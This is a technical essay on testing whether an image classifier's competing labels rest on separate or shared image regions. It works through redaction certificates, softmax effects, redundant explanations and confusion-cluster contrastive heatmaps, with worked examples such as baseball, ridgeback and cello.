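The score for "ballplayer" rose by 65% after the first redaction. The rise comes from softmax, not from any new evidence of a ballplayer in the photograph. When the score for "baseball" drops, the share it loses goes to the other labels. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the same effect for their photograph of a cat and a dog, where removing the dog raises the score for "cat".

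This makes the "spared" condition easier to meet than it looks. For example, in an invented classifier with three labels, labels 1 and 2 originally have equal logits, and each gets nearly half the score.

| | Logits | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| Redaction X | (0, 2.5, 0) | 0.071 | 0.859 | 0.071 |
| Redaction Y | (−1.65, −0.24, 0) | 0.097 | 0.398 | 0.505 |

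Redaction X lowers the logit of label 2 by 1.5, but label 2's score rises from 0.495 to 0.859 because the logit of label 1 falls even more. Redaction Y lowers the logit of label 2 by 4.24, so label 3, which started with under 1% of the score, now ranks first. Label 2 still counts as spared at δ = 0.2, because its new score of 0.398 is just above 80% of 0.495. Label 1 counts as silenced under both redactions.

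When two labels hold nearly the whole score before and after a redaction, the condition adds nothing. If label 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, label 2 must rise to about 0.9. The redaction only has to shift the gap between the two logits by about 2.2 in favour of label 2, which it could do by removing evidence for label 1 or evidence against label 2. Two breed labels for one dog might pass the test in this way, if the back favours one breed over the other and the muzzle does the reverse, so parts of one object can look like separate regions.

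A simple correction is to leave out the silenced label and compare $p_2/(1-p_1)$ before and after the redaction. This is the score label 2 would have if label 1 were not on the list. Under redaction X it goes from 0.982 to 0.924, so label 2 still counts as spared. Under redaction Y it drops to 0.44, less than half its original value, so label 2 no longer counts as spared. For the real photograph, the corrected score of "ballplayer" goes from 0.994 to 0.884, which is 89% of its original value, so this half of the verdict still holds.

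It is worth checking the logits too, because even the corrected score hardly moves when a label is far ahead of the rest. Because a common shift in the logits changes no score, the quantity to compare is the lead of label 2 over all labels outside the pair,

$$z_2 - \ln \sum_{j \ne 1,2} e^{z_j} = \ln \frac{p_2}{1 - p_1 - p_2}.$$

The right-hand side needs only the two scores, so anyone can calculate it from published figures. Before the redaction, the other 998 labels held 0.003 of the score, and the lead of "ballplayer" over them was about 5.1. Afterwards they held 0.105, and the lead was about 2.0. "Ballplayer" thus lost about 3 logits relative to the other labels, and the same calculation for "baseball" gives a loss of about 5.2. (The 0.003 comes from rounded scores, so these losses could be off by about 0.4.)

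The redaction clearly affected "baseball" more than "ballplayer", but it affected both. The 19 segments may have contained some evidence for the player as well, or the blank patches may have raised unrelated labels, an effect that can depend on the fill colour. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, because a falling logit for "ballplayer" and rising logits for everything else would change them in the same way. There is no established threshold for an acceptable loss, but reporting the lead next to each certificate would show when a label described as "spared" has lost much of its evidence.

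### A moving van that isn't there

When "moving van" passed the test on an image with no van, the certificate may still have been valid, because the definition concerns only how scores change when pixels are blanked. The score for "moving van" was raised by a different region from the one behind the other label. The certificate makes such an error easier to catch, since a reviewer can check whether the region given for "moving van" contains a van.

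This example used δ = 0.4, so a label counted as silenced if its score fell to 40% of the original or less, and as spared if it kept at least 60%. The spider and the bee on Inception-v3 also passed as δ-disjoint at 0.4, but the test that found "garden spider" and "barn spider" share a region used 0.2. Since a pair can fail at 0.2 and pass at 0.4, the contrast between the spider pairs would be more convincing if all of them had been tested at the same tolerance.

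A looser tolerance matters most for labels with low scores. To bring a label from $p$ to $\delta p$, a redaction has to reduce its lead over all other labels combined by

$$\ln \frac{1 - \delta p}{\delta\,(1-p)}.$$

At δ = 0.2, a label that starts at 0.9 must lose 3.7 logits to drop below the threshold, one at 0.5 must lose 2.2, and one close to zero must lose 1.6. At δ = 0.4, a label close to zero needs to lose only 0.9. A small disturbance almost anywhere in the image can push such a label below the threshold. Mummani and colleagues report that their method often performs poorly on labels with very small scores. They suspect that the network doesn't use any coherent set of segments for these labels. The small drop needed to cross the threshold may also be a reason.

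### Newer segmentation models

Meta, which developed SAM, has since released SAM 2 and SAM 3, and published SAM 3.1 on 27 March 2026. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), this version mainly speeds up object tracking in video. The bigger change for still photographs came with SAM 3, which accepts a short noun phrase, as well as points and boxes, and marks every instance of the named object in the image. Meta gives a running time of 30 milliseconds for an image with more than 100 detected objects, measured on a data-centre processor, not a laptop.

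No one appears to have published a rerun of the test with any of these models. Swapping the segmentation would be simple, because the definitions don't mention segments and the classifier still decides whether a region passes. One could also prompt SAM 3 with "baseball" and "ballplayer" and redact the regions it marks. That would test the narrower question of whether each label depends on the object it names. The classifier may also use the field or the glove as evidence for "baseball".

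Text prompts might also help with the moving van. *SAM 3* (Carion et al., 2026) separates deciding whether a concept is present from locating it. If the model finds no moving van in the image, that would be a reason to distrust the label even when its region passes the test. But the check would depend on the model's accuracy, and Meta reports that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised terms outside its training, such as "platelet" in medical images.

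### Labels with several sufficient regions

Redaction works best when a label depends on one place in the image, but often any one of several places would be enough. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original top label when a masking colour covers everything else. An image of a peacock can have many explanations because different parts of the bird are each enough to identify it.

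Some of these regions lie outside the object. ResNet-50 classifies one photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Chockler and colleagues found two small regions that include part of the racket and are each enough to produce this label, with scores of about 0.23. A piece of the player's shorts was also enough, with a score of 0.25.

To measure how common this is, they searched 3,923 ImageNet images for explanations that don't overlap, again with ResNet-50. They found at least two in 3,590 images (92%). Many of these regions produce the right label with low confidence, as the shorts do. When they required each region to reach at least 90% of the original score, 1,871 images (48%) still had two or more. An earlier tool called SAG, which searches a fixed grid of 7 × 7 squares, found two or more in 1,166 images at its own 90% setting, so the count depends on the search method. It also depends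 on the classifier, since a vision transformer yielded fewer explanations per image than ResNet-50.

In the removal test, suppressing a label may therefore require blanking every region that could support it. With only the racket blanked, the classifier may still predict "racket" from the shorts. The test then has to blank the shorts too, which could suppress a second label that depends on the player's clothes. The test could therefore fail to separate the two labels even though the racket and the clothes are different objects.

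Redundant regions also make the search harder. The score may barely move until the program has blanked the last alternative, so there is little sign before then that the search is on the right track. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with $n$ pixels can have as many as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ explanations. Their example is an all-green image and a classifier that only checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, so any half of the image is enough. Applied to 20 segments instead of pixels, the formula gives 184,756.

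Chockler and colleagues only explain the top label of each image, so their figures do not measure how often redundancy spoils the test for a pair of labels. The example of segments A, B and C above shows how it can. Either A or B is sufficient for label 1, and either B or C is sufficient for label 2. Blanking A and B suppresses label 1 and spares label 2, while blanking B and C suppresses label 2 and spares label 1. Both redactions must include B, so no two separate regions can do this. Blanking all three segments suppresses both labels, so by the definitions of Mummani and colleagues the pair counts as resting on one shared region, although A matters only to label 1 and C only to label 2.

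## Ridgeback or Labrador: testing for one shared region

When the search for separate regions fails, Mummani and colleagues look for a single region that suppresses both labels. They call two labels δ-overlapping if the labels are not δ-disjoint and there is a set of pixels $S$ with

$$f_1(I_S) \le \delta p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(I_S) \le \delta p_2.$$

At δ = 0.2, redacting the certificate set $S$ must leave each label with at most a fifth of its original score. A pair can be neither δ-disjoint nor δ-overlapping if no redaction brings both labels below their limits.

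### Redacting by two rankings

The program ranks all the segments by their average attribution for label 1 and blanks them in that order until the scores for both labels have fallen far enough. The blanked segments form $S_1$. It then repeats this on the original image, using the ranking for label 2, to get $S_2$. This time it doesn't divide the segments between the labels beforehand, so a segment can belong to both sets.

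Redacting either set already suppresses both labels, but Mummani and colleagues keep only the segments the two sets share, $S_1 \cap S_2$. This makes the certificate smaller and limits it to segments that ranked high for both labels. They expect a large intersection when both labels depend on the same object. Dropping segments from the sets restores part of the image, so they also check that redacting the intersection alone still suppresses both labels.

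This expectation can fail even when two labels share all their evidence. Suppose both labels need segments A and B, so that hiding either segment suppresses both labels. If A ranks first for label 1 and B ranks first for label 2, the program stops after one redaction each time, with $S_1 = \{A\}$ and $S_2 = \{B\}$. Their intersection is empty, so redacting it suppresses neither label. But the definition only requires some set $S$, and A alone qualifies. An empty intersection is therefore no evidence against a shared region, and in that case it is better to test $S_1$ and $S_2$ as certificates.

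### The dog photograph

Mummani and colleagues applied the search to the ridgeback photograph, using VGG-16 and δ = 0.2. When they blanked segments in the order of the "Rhodesian ridgeback" ranking, both labels were below their limits at the ninth redaction.

| | Original score | Limit at δ = 0.2 | After nine redactions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rhodesian ridgeback" | 0.6275 | 0.1255 | 0.0008 | 0.1% |
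| "Labrador retriever" | 0.1596 | 0.0319 | 0.0135 | 8.5% |
| All other labels | 0.2129 | – | 0.9857 | – |

They repeated the procedure with the "Labrador retriever" ranking and confirmed that the intersection of the two sets also suppresses both labels. They therefore count the pair as δ-overlapping.

Softmax makes this result harder to get, whereas it made the result in the test for separate regions easier to get. To suppress both labels, a redaction has to move their score to labels outside the pair. The two breeds started with a combined score of 0.787 and may keep at most 0.157, so their combined lead over the other 998 labels has to fall by at least 3.0 logits. For "baseball" and "ballplayer", which started with a combined score of 0.997, the lead has to fall by at least 7.2 logits.

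The nine redactions lowered "Rhodesian ridgeback" by about 8.2 logits and "Labrador retriever" by about 4.0, relative to the labels outside the pair. The ridgeback's score was originally four times the Labrador's, but after the redactions the Labrador's was about 17 times the ridgeback's. The blanked segments apparently supported both breeds but favoured the ridgeback, which makes sense because they were chosen for their importance to that label.

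The score may also have dropped because it moved to other breeds on the list, in which case VGG-16 still recognised a dog. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a similar shift on ResNet-50. When they masked a region of a photograph of a colobus monkey, the top label changed to "guenon", another monkey. They conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to tell which monkey it was. A redaction could similarly suppress two dog breeds by hiding what distinguishes them from a third. The labels that rank highest after the redaction would show whether this happened.

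### Why overlap is harder to prove than separation

One successful pair of regions proves that two labels are δ-disjoint. Proving that two labels are δ-overlapping also requires showing that no such pair exists, which redacting $S$ can't do.

A false certificate is easy to make. Blanking the region for "baseball" or "ballplayer" suppresses that label, so blanking both regions would probably suppress both labels. Someone could then present the combined region as evidence that the labels share a region, even though the labels are δ-disjoint. Mummani and colleagues avoid this by searching for separate regions first, but a reader who receives only $S$ doesn't know how thorough that search was.

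With $k$ segments there are $3^k$ ways to choose two separate regions, but a complete check needs only $2^k$ runs of the classifier, one for each possible redaction. The reader can record both scores each time and then look for two successful redactions that share no segment. Checking a certificate of nine segments takes 512 runs, which is feasible, but checking all the segments of a 100-segment image takes about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Even that would not settle whether two separate regions exist, because the definition is about pixels, and a region that works might cut through a segment.

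Mummani and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of checking every way to divide $S$, but a full check has to cover the whole image. Suppose "baseball" needs both the ball and the field, and "ballplayer" needs both the player and the field. Redacting the field suppresses both labels, so the field, taken as $S$, looks like a good certificate of overlap. The labels are nevertheless δ-disjoint, because redacting the ball suppresses only "baseball" and redacting the player suppresses only "ballplayer". Dividing the field would never reveal this, because the ball and the player are outside it.

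Hiding more of an image can raise a label's score, as it did for "ballplayer" when segments disappeared. This makes the search harder, because even if hiding a region fails to suppress a label, hiding a smaller region inside it might succeed. Kelly and Chockler found a related effect in the top label. Given only a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug, ResNet-50 chose the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. With the complete photograph, the label was "ladybug" again.

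A fast and complete check also seems unlikely to exist, for theoretical reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of inputs whose change alters a neural network's prediction, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof concerns a single prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about pairs of labels. A δ-overlapping verdict means only that a particular search, with particular segments, found no separate regions.

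### The aircraft carrier and the projectile

Mummani and colleagues propose a heuristic verifier that tries to expose a false certificate by splitting it into two separate regions. The verifier applies the slower, attribution-free search mentioned in the previous section to the segments of $S$. To measure a segment's importance, it blanks that segment along with those already chosen, then subtracts the percentage drop in label 2 from the percentage drop in label 1.

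Suppose, with invented numbers, that "aircraft carrier" scores 0.40 and "projectile" 0.30 after some redactions. If blanking one more segment lowers the scores to 0.20 and 0.27, the drops are 50% and 10%. The segment's importance for "aircraft carrier" is the difference between the two drops, 40. A segment that halves both scores has an importance of zero.

The verifier then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty region and add the most important segment for label 1.
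2. Among the segments that touch the region, add the most important one. Measure importance again after each addition.
3. When no important neighbour is left, start again from a different segment, and continue until no important segments remain for label 1.
4. Build a region for label 2 in the same way.
5. Discard any segments that appear in both regions, redact each region separately, and check the conditions for δ-disjoint labels.

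If the conditions hold, the verifier has found separate regions, and the certificate of overlap is false.

Mummani and colleagues demonstrated this on an image for which ResNet-50 gives the labels "aircraft carrier" and "projectile". They had already found that these labels are δ-disjoint at δ = 0.2. They combined the two labels' regions into one set and submitted it as a certificate of overlap. The verifier divided the set into a part for each label and a shared part. Redacting each label's part in turn met the conditions for δ-disjoint labels, so the verifier correctly rejected the certificate.

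A rejection is conclusive because the two regions it produces are proof that anyone can check. A failure to reject is much weaker evidence. The verifier evaluates one segment at a time, so when a label has several sufficient regions, each may look unimportant. The verifier also can't find the ball and the player in the example above if it receives only the field. The carrier image was a fairly easy test in this respect, since the submitted set contained two regions already known to work.

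### The whole image as a certificate

The definition of δ-overlapping does not limit the size of $S$, so $S$ can be the entire image. VGG-16 then receives a uniform image of the average colour and will usually give both labels very low scores.

We can estimate how often this works because the scores on the blank image still add up to 1. "Labrador retriever" has to fall to 0.0319 or less, and at most 31 of the 1,000 labels can score above that at once. For "Rhodesian ridgeback", the limit is 0.1255, and at most seven labels can score above it.

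A blank image doesn't suppress every label, though. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that patches that look empty to a person can still carry information for a neural network. Kelly and Chockler explicitly allow for a fully masked image that keeps the original top label. Labels with very small scores are also an exception because, at δ = 0.2, a label that starts at 0.005 has to fall to 0.001, which is the average score across 1,000 labels.

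For most pairs with high scores, however, redacting the whole image suppresses both labels. The requirement that some $S$ suppress both then adds almost nothing, and "δ-overlapping" comes close to meaning "not δ-disjoint". Two labels could be classed as δ-overlapping because they share their evidence, or because each has several sufficient regions that prevent a clean separation.

The same problem arises when researchers look for pixels sufficient to keep a label. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, note that the set of all inputs always qualifies. They train networks to produce an explanation with each prediction, and penalize the explanation's size so that the networks don't just select every input. Kelly and Chockler's definition excludes unnecessary pixels, because a set counts only if no smaller set within it is also sufficient.

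A small certificate is therefore much more informative than a large one. If blanking 5% of an image suppresses two labels that both had high scores, they probably depend on something in that area. If it takes 90% of the image, we learn almost nothing. The number of segments is a rough guide to size, because a single segment could be a dog's ear or the whole lawn, so reports should also include the area of $S$. A small certificate is weaker evidence when the labels had low scores to begin with, because such labels are easy to suppress. Even with high scores, it doesn't prove overlap, as the example of the field shows.

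Requiring $S$ to contain no unnecessary segments would not rule out combined regions. The regions for "baseball" and "ballplayer" together might contain no unnecessary segments, because restoring any one segment would bring back one of the labels. A reader could first remove unnecessary segments from $S$, then restore the remaining ones one at a time and check which labels return. If each segment brings back only one label, $S$ is probably two separate regions joined together. If the same segments bring back both labels, that is much better evidence of a shared region. Testing nine segments this way takes only nine runs of the classifier.

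### Identical maps with different verdicts

The verdict also depends on how strictly the test defines "suppressed" and "spared". Another invented example with two regions, A and B, shows how much this can matter. It gives each label's output as a share of that label's score on the full image.

In model P, label 1 keeps 0.8 when only A is visible and 0.2 when only B is visible. In model Q, it keeps 0.6 with only A and 0 with only B. In both models, label 2 has the same values with A and B swapped, and both labels keep 0 on the blank image.

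| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley map (A, B) for label 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Shapley map (A, B) for label 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| A removed: label 1, label 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6 |
| B removed: label 1, label 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0 |
| Verdict at δ = 0.2 | δ-disjoint | δ-overlapping |

The maps are identical because the Shapley value of A for label 1 is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.8$ in model P and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.8$ in model Q.

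In model Q, removing A suppresses label 1 completely but also lowers label 2's score by 40%, which is too much for label 2 to count as spared at δ = 0.2. The only region that suppresses both labels is the whole image, A and B together. A person looking at the maps would say that label 1 rests mainly on A and label 2 mainly on B. The δ-overlapping verdict is correct by the definition, but "one shared region" describes this case poorly.

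At δ = 0.4, model Q becomes δ-disjoint, since label 2 now needs to keep only 60%. Raising δ can change a verdict from δ-overlapping to δ-disjoint but never the other way round. It would therefore be more informative to report the smallest δ at which two given regions pass,

$$\delta^* = \max\left\{\frac{f_1(I_{S_1})}{p_1},\; 1-\frac{f_2(I_{S_1})}{p_2},\; \frac{f_2(I_{S_2})}{p_2},\; 1-\frac{f_1(I_{S_2})}{p_1}\right\}.$$

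This is 0.2 for model P and 0.4 for model Q. If $\delta^*$ is above 0.5, the regions don't pass at any tolerance the definition allows. A search that stops as soon as it reaches δ = 0.2 will tend to give values just under 0.2, so the search must continue past that point to find the best pair.

### The spider and the bee

The photograph of a spider and a bee tests both verdicts on one image. It comes from ImageNet's "garden spider" class. Mummani and colleagues tested several pairs from the top five labels of Inception-v3:

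| Pair of labels | Verdict | δ |
|---|---|---|
| "Garden spider" and "bee" | δ-disjoint | 0.4 |
| "Black and gold garden spider" and "bee" | δ-disjoint | 0.4 |
| "Garden spider" and "barn spider" | δ-overlapping | 0.2 |

The results agree with what a person sees in the photograph. Comparing the two labels is a better test than comparing a baseball photograph with a dog photograph, because the image and the network stay the same.

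The different tolerances still weaken the comparison, because changing δ alone switches the verdict for model Q. If a search with δ at 0.4 also found no separate regions for "garden spider" and "barn spider", the tolerance could not explain the contrast.

### How much evidence there is

Mummani and colleagues tested their method on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, three networks from 2014 and 2015. They illustrate it with selected images, mostly from ImageNet's validation set, and conclude that it performs well on these. They note the poor results for very small scores but don't otherwise report how often the method succeeds. Measuring that would require many images where the correct verdict is known in advance. No one appears to have published a replication or a direct follow-up.

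Running time may be one obstacle to a larger test. On the same laptop, the search for a shared region adds 16 seconds, so a pair that goes through both searches takes 222 seconds. The heuristic verifier adds another 900 seconds, for a total of almost 19 minutes. Running the verifier on all ten pairs among the top five labels would take two and a half hours.

Faster hardware would probably help. Kelly and Chockler's tool, which also masks parts of an image and reruns the classifier, takes about six seconds per image for ResNet-50 on an A100, a data-centre processor. It solves a different problem, so the times are not directly comparable.

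In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence on the related question of how often removing a region affects another label more than the intended one. They tested two versions of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text description, on 27,708 images from COCO and 1,943 from VOC, two collections of photographs with marked objects. They divided each image into eight regions, prevented CLIP from using one region at a time, and measured how much each label's score fell. For each image, they selected the region whose removal lowered the target label's score most.

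Liu and colleagues then kept the cases in which at least half of this region was inside the target object's box and removing it lowered the target label's score more than it lowered the other labels' scores on average. In 64–65% of these cases on COCO and 41–42% on VOC, some other label's score fell even further. Excluding labels for other objects marked in the image reduced these rates by less than two percentage points, so the label that fell further often named something that wasn't marked in the image.

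In most of these failures, choosing a different region would not have helped. In 92–94% of the failures on COCO and 69–73% on VOC, whichever of the eight regions was removed, at least one other label's score fell more than the target's. CLIP may use the same evidence for many labels, or eight regions may be too few to separate them.

Some of the differences were small, and the rates dropped to 35–36% on COCO and 12–14% on VOC when Liu and colleagues counted only cases in which another label fell by at least half a logit more than the target. They also compared the target with whichever other label fell most, out of 79 on COCO and 19 on VOC, even if that label never had a high score. The rates therefore don't measure how often two top-ranked labels share a region. They suggest that removing part of an object commonly lowers several labels at once, so a joint drop on its own is weak evidence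 that two labels are competing names for that object.

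## Cello, violin and guitar: grouping labels that compete for one object

The removal test does not use the classifier's behavior on other images, although a network that often ranks "cello" and "violin" high together probably distinguishes the two instruments poorly. Xie and colleagues use such patterns to group an image's top labels before drawing any map. They call each group a confusion cluster and treat its labels as competing for one object.

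Their main example is a photograph with a cello on the right and another stringed instrument on the left. ResNet-50 gives it these top five labels:

| Label | Score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "Cello" | 0.839 | 1 |
| "Acoustic guitar" | 0.081 | 2 |
| "Banjo" | 0.036 | 2 |
| "Violin" | 0.021 | 1 |
| "Electric guitar" | 0.008 | 2 |

"Cello" and "violin" compete for the instrument on the right, and the other three labels, including "acoustic guitar", compete for the one on the left. The main rival of "cello" is therefore "violin", although a reader going by the ranking alone would pick "acoustic guitar".

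### Learning which labels compete

Grouping labels by how much their heatmaps overlap had failed for lack of a workable threshold. In an older example, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to VGG-16 and a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. This method traces a label's output back through the network one layer at a time. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, and each showed both animals, so any overlap threshold would have put the two labels in one group.

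Xie and colleagues instead run the classifier on a large set of images, typically its training images, and record the top labels for each one. They treat each list as a short document and each label as a word, so they can group labels using a familiar method from text analysis, finding words that tend to appear in the same documents. This step requires only the classifier's own lists, not the correct labels.

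Hierarchical latent tree analysis, the method used to group the labels, builds a tree with the labels at the bottom. Each label is a variable that is 1 if the label appears in a list and 0 if it does not. Above the labels, the program adds hidden variables that account for labels appearing together, such as one above "hare" and "wood rabbit". A further layer accounts for whole groups appearing together. The program looks for a tree with a high Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the lists and penalises extra variables.

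The tree is built once per classifier. For a new image, the program keeps only the part of the tree that leads to the image's top labels and cuts it just above the lowest layer of hidden variables. Labels that remain connected form a cluster. The height of the cut is a choice, and a higher cut would merge clusters, but it is the same for every image and doesn't depend on a heatmap.

"Screwdriver" and "syringe" are far apart in the WordNet hierarchy but close together in the tree, because the classifier confuses long, thin objects with one another, whatever their purpose. Someone who looked for competing labels only among words with related meanings would miss this pair.

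Williamson and colleagues also use the classifier's behaviour to identify a label's rivals, but they rely on a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier gives images of one class the label of another. This requires correctly labelled images and counts only mistakes. If the classifier correctly labelled images "cello" but regularly ranked "violin" second, the table would not record that, although the lists that Xie and colleagues collect would include it.

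However, the clusters in a fixed tree describe what the classifier usually does, so they can be wrong about a particular photograph. Suppose an image shows only a cello, and "acoustic guitar" comes second because of the shape of the cello's body. The two labels then compete for one object, but the tree still puts them in different clusters.

### Two subtractions

Once the labels are in clusters, Xie and colleagues draw maps in two stages. The first stage compares clusters, and the second compares labels within a cluster. They treat a cluster $C$ as one compound label, with

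$$P(C) = \sum_{c \in C} p_c, \qquad z_C = \ln \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}.$$

In the photograph, the cello cluster has a score of 0.860 and the guitar cluster 0.125. Grad-CAM or another attribution method can produce a map $H_C$ for a cluster, as it would for a single label.

If there are at least two clusters, the map for cluster $C_i$ is

$$\hat H_{C_i} = \max\big(0,\; H_{C_i} - H_{\text{other clusters}}\big).$$

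It keeps the pixels that matter more for this cluster than for the others. In the example, it keeps the right side of the image for "cello" and "violin" and the left side for the guitars and the banjo.

Within cluster $C_i$, the map for label $c$ is

$$\hat H_c = M_i \times \max\big(0,\; H_c - H_{C_i \setminus c}\big),$$

where $H_{C_i \setminus c}$ is the map for the other labels in the same cluster. $M_i$ is 1 wherever the first-stage map is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the comparison between "cello" and "violin" stays on the cello. There it marks the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". Xie and colleagues find this plausible, since a cello has a large body and the middle of its strings looks much like a violin's. In the other cluster, the maps mark the lower body for "acoustic guitar", the bridge for "banjo" and the strings for "electric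 guitar".

A simpler, one-stage method subtracts the map of all other top labels at once. The scores show why this works poorly for "cello". When a compound label's logit changes with a pixel, the change is an average over its members, weighted by their scores:

$$\frac{\partial z_C}{\partial x} = \sum_{c \in C} \frac{p_c}{P(C)}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}.$$

The four labels other than "cello" total 0.146, and "violin" accounts for 0.021 of that, or 14%. A gradient-based map of these four labels therefore consists mostly of evidence for guitars and the banjo. Subtracting that map shows why the cello isn't a guitar, which was already clear. The second stage of the two-stage method subtracts only "violin".

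Eriksson and colleagues saw a more extreme form of the problem when they repeated earlier experiments on birds. Subtracting the average of all other species barely changed the maps, because each species had only a tiny weight. When they weighted the species by their scores instead, the maps showed what separated the leading candidates.

### How the maps did in tests

To find out whether a map really marks what favours one label over its rivals, Xie and colleagues delete pixels in the order of their importance on the map. The label's score should fall and the rivals' combined score should rise. They combine the two in a contrastive score,

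$$s(r) = P(c)\,\big(1 - P(C')\big),$$

computed after the first $r-1$ pixels are gone, where $C'$ contains the rivals. Only pixels with at least half the map's highest value count. Let $m$ be their number and $n$ the number of pixels in the image. The first measure, CAUC, is the area under the curve,

$$\mathrm{CAUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{m} s(r),$$

so lower is better. When several maps are compared, $m$ is the smallest of their pixel counts. The second measure, CDROP, is the total drop, divided by a penalty for large regions:

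$$\mathrm{CDROP} = \frac{s(1) - s(m+1)}{\log_2\!\big(1 + \max(m,\tau)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is 5% of the pixels, and a higher score is better. A region that covers up to 5% of the image has no penalty, because the denominator is then 1.

Xie and colleagues computed both measures on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. For each image they used the top five labels, or fewer if fewer were enough to exceed a combined score of 0.95. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50.

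| Method | CAUC, Grad-CAM | CAUC, RISE | CDROP, Grad-CAM | CDROP, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 0.00754 | 0.00518 | 0.0684 | 0.0819 |
| One stage, subtracting | 0.00719 | 0.00465 | 0.0701 | 0.0835 |
| One stage, multiplying | 0.00768 | 0.00496 | 0.0522 | 0.0701 |
| Two stages | 0.00578 | 0.00408 | 0.0821 | 0.0897 |

The two-stage maps are best in every column, and the methods rank in the same order on GoogleNet. The multiplying method, from Wang and Vasconcelos's *SCOUT*, multiplies a label's map by an inverted map of its rivals. Xie and colleagues rank it above one-stage subtraction in one sentence of their results, but their tables show the reverse in all eight comparisons.

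The comparison somewhat favours the two-stage maps because it takes a label's rivals from that label's confusion cluster. Two-stage maps contrast the label with exactly these rivals, while one-stage maps contrast it with every top label. The result therefore shows that the two-stage maps work as designed, but not whether the clusters group labels that belong to one object.

The user study tested whether people can read the maps. Participants saw a photograph with two heatmaps and two confusing labels, and had to match each heatmap to its label. In one example, the labels were "ambulance" and "police van", and only one of the two-stage maps marked the red cross on the vehicle. Sixty participants were experts (postgraduates who had trained image networks) and 60 were first-year undergraduates who had not. Each person saw only one kind of map and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

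| Maps | Experts: accuracy | Experts: confidence | Non-experts: accuracy | Non-experts: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| One stage, multiplying | 0.57 | 2.6 | 0.51 | 2.8 |
| Two stages | 0.83 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 3.4 |

With separate maps, both groups scored slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the 95% intervals just exclude 0.5. This is possibly because everyone saw a limited choice of images, and small accidental differences between near-identical maps may have misled many people. Separate maps did not help, and the low confidence ratings suggest that participants noticed this.

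The study gives more evidence about subtraction than about clusters. When all the top labels of an image fall into one cluster, the two-stage method does the same as one-stage subtraction. Xie and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving one-stage subtraction out of the study. So we don't know how much of the improvement to 0.83 would remain if participants compared these two methods on images with several clusters.

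### Keyboard and mouse

Labels can appear together in a classifier's lists because they compete for one object, or because the photographs often contain two objects. Xie and colleagues' tree receives only the lists, so it can't distinguish these cases. It therefore has a hidden variable above "mouse" and "computer keyboard", just as it has one above "hare" and "wood rabbit".

They defend the grouping by treating the keyboard and the mouse as one composite object for which the two labels compete. This works for drawing maps, because the first stage marks the whole arrangement and the second separates its parts, producing one map for the keyboard and another for the mouse. But if any two things that often appear together count as one object, a ball and a player could also be one, so the cluster can't be used to tell whether two labels name two objects or are competing guesses about one.

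A confusion matrix would have the same fault, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label. If a desk photograph is labeled "mouse" and the classifier predicts "computer keyboard", that counts as a mistake even though both objects are in the picture.

A shared cluster is a reason to suspect that labels compete, but someone still has to check the image. The cello shows why the removal test, which checks whether each label has its own region, may not be enough to settle the question.

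### Two parts of one cello

The second-stage maps mark the bottom of the cello for "cello" and the strings for "violin". Xie and colleagues report that deleting the first region lowers the score for "cello" and raises the score for "violin", as the removal test requires for that region. If deleting the strings lowered the score for "violin" and raised the score for "cello" by enough, the two labels would count as δ-disjoint, even though both are applied to the same instrument.

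The main objection to reading the test's result as a statement about objects is that the definition requires two regions that don't overlap, but not that they belong to different objects. Mummani and colleagues write that the δ-disjoint case corresponds to two distinct kinds of entity in the input, but that doesn't follow when the competing labels differ in local details.

How often it fails depends on whether real parts meet the thresholds. There appears to be no published test of this, but the figures for the cello allow a partial check. They give the contrastive score for deleting pixels according to three maps, with "violin" as the only rival. The score starts at 0.839 × (1 − 0.021) = 0.821. Assuming the usual ResNet-50 input of 224 × 224 pixels, undoing the size penalty in CDROP gives the final contrastive score, $s$. The final "cello" score, $p$, is at least $s$, because $s$ is $p$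 times a number no greater than 1. It is at most $\sqrt{s}$, because the "violin" score cannot exceed $1-p$, so $s \ge p^2$.

| Map for "cello" | Pixels deleted | Share of image | Contrastive score left | "Cello" keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 2,377 | 4.7% | 0.32 | 38–67% |
| One stage, subtracting | 7,686 | 15.3% | 0.09 | 10–35% |
| Separate | 12,402 | 24.7% | 0.03 | 3–20% |

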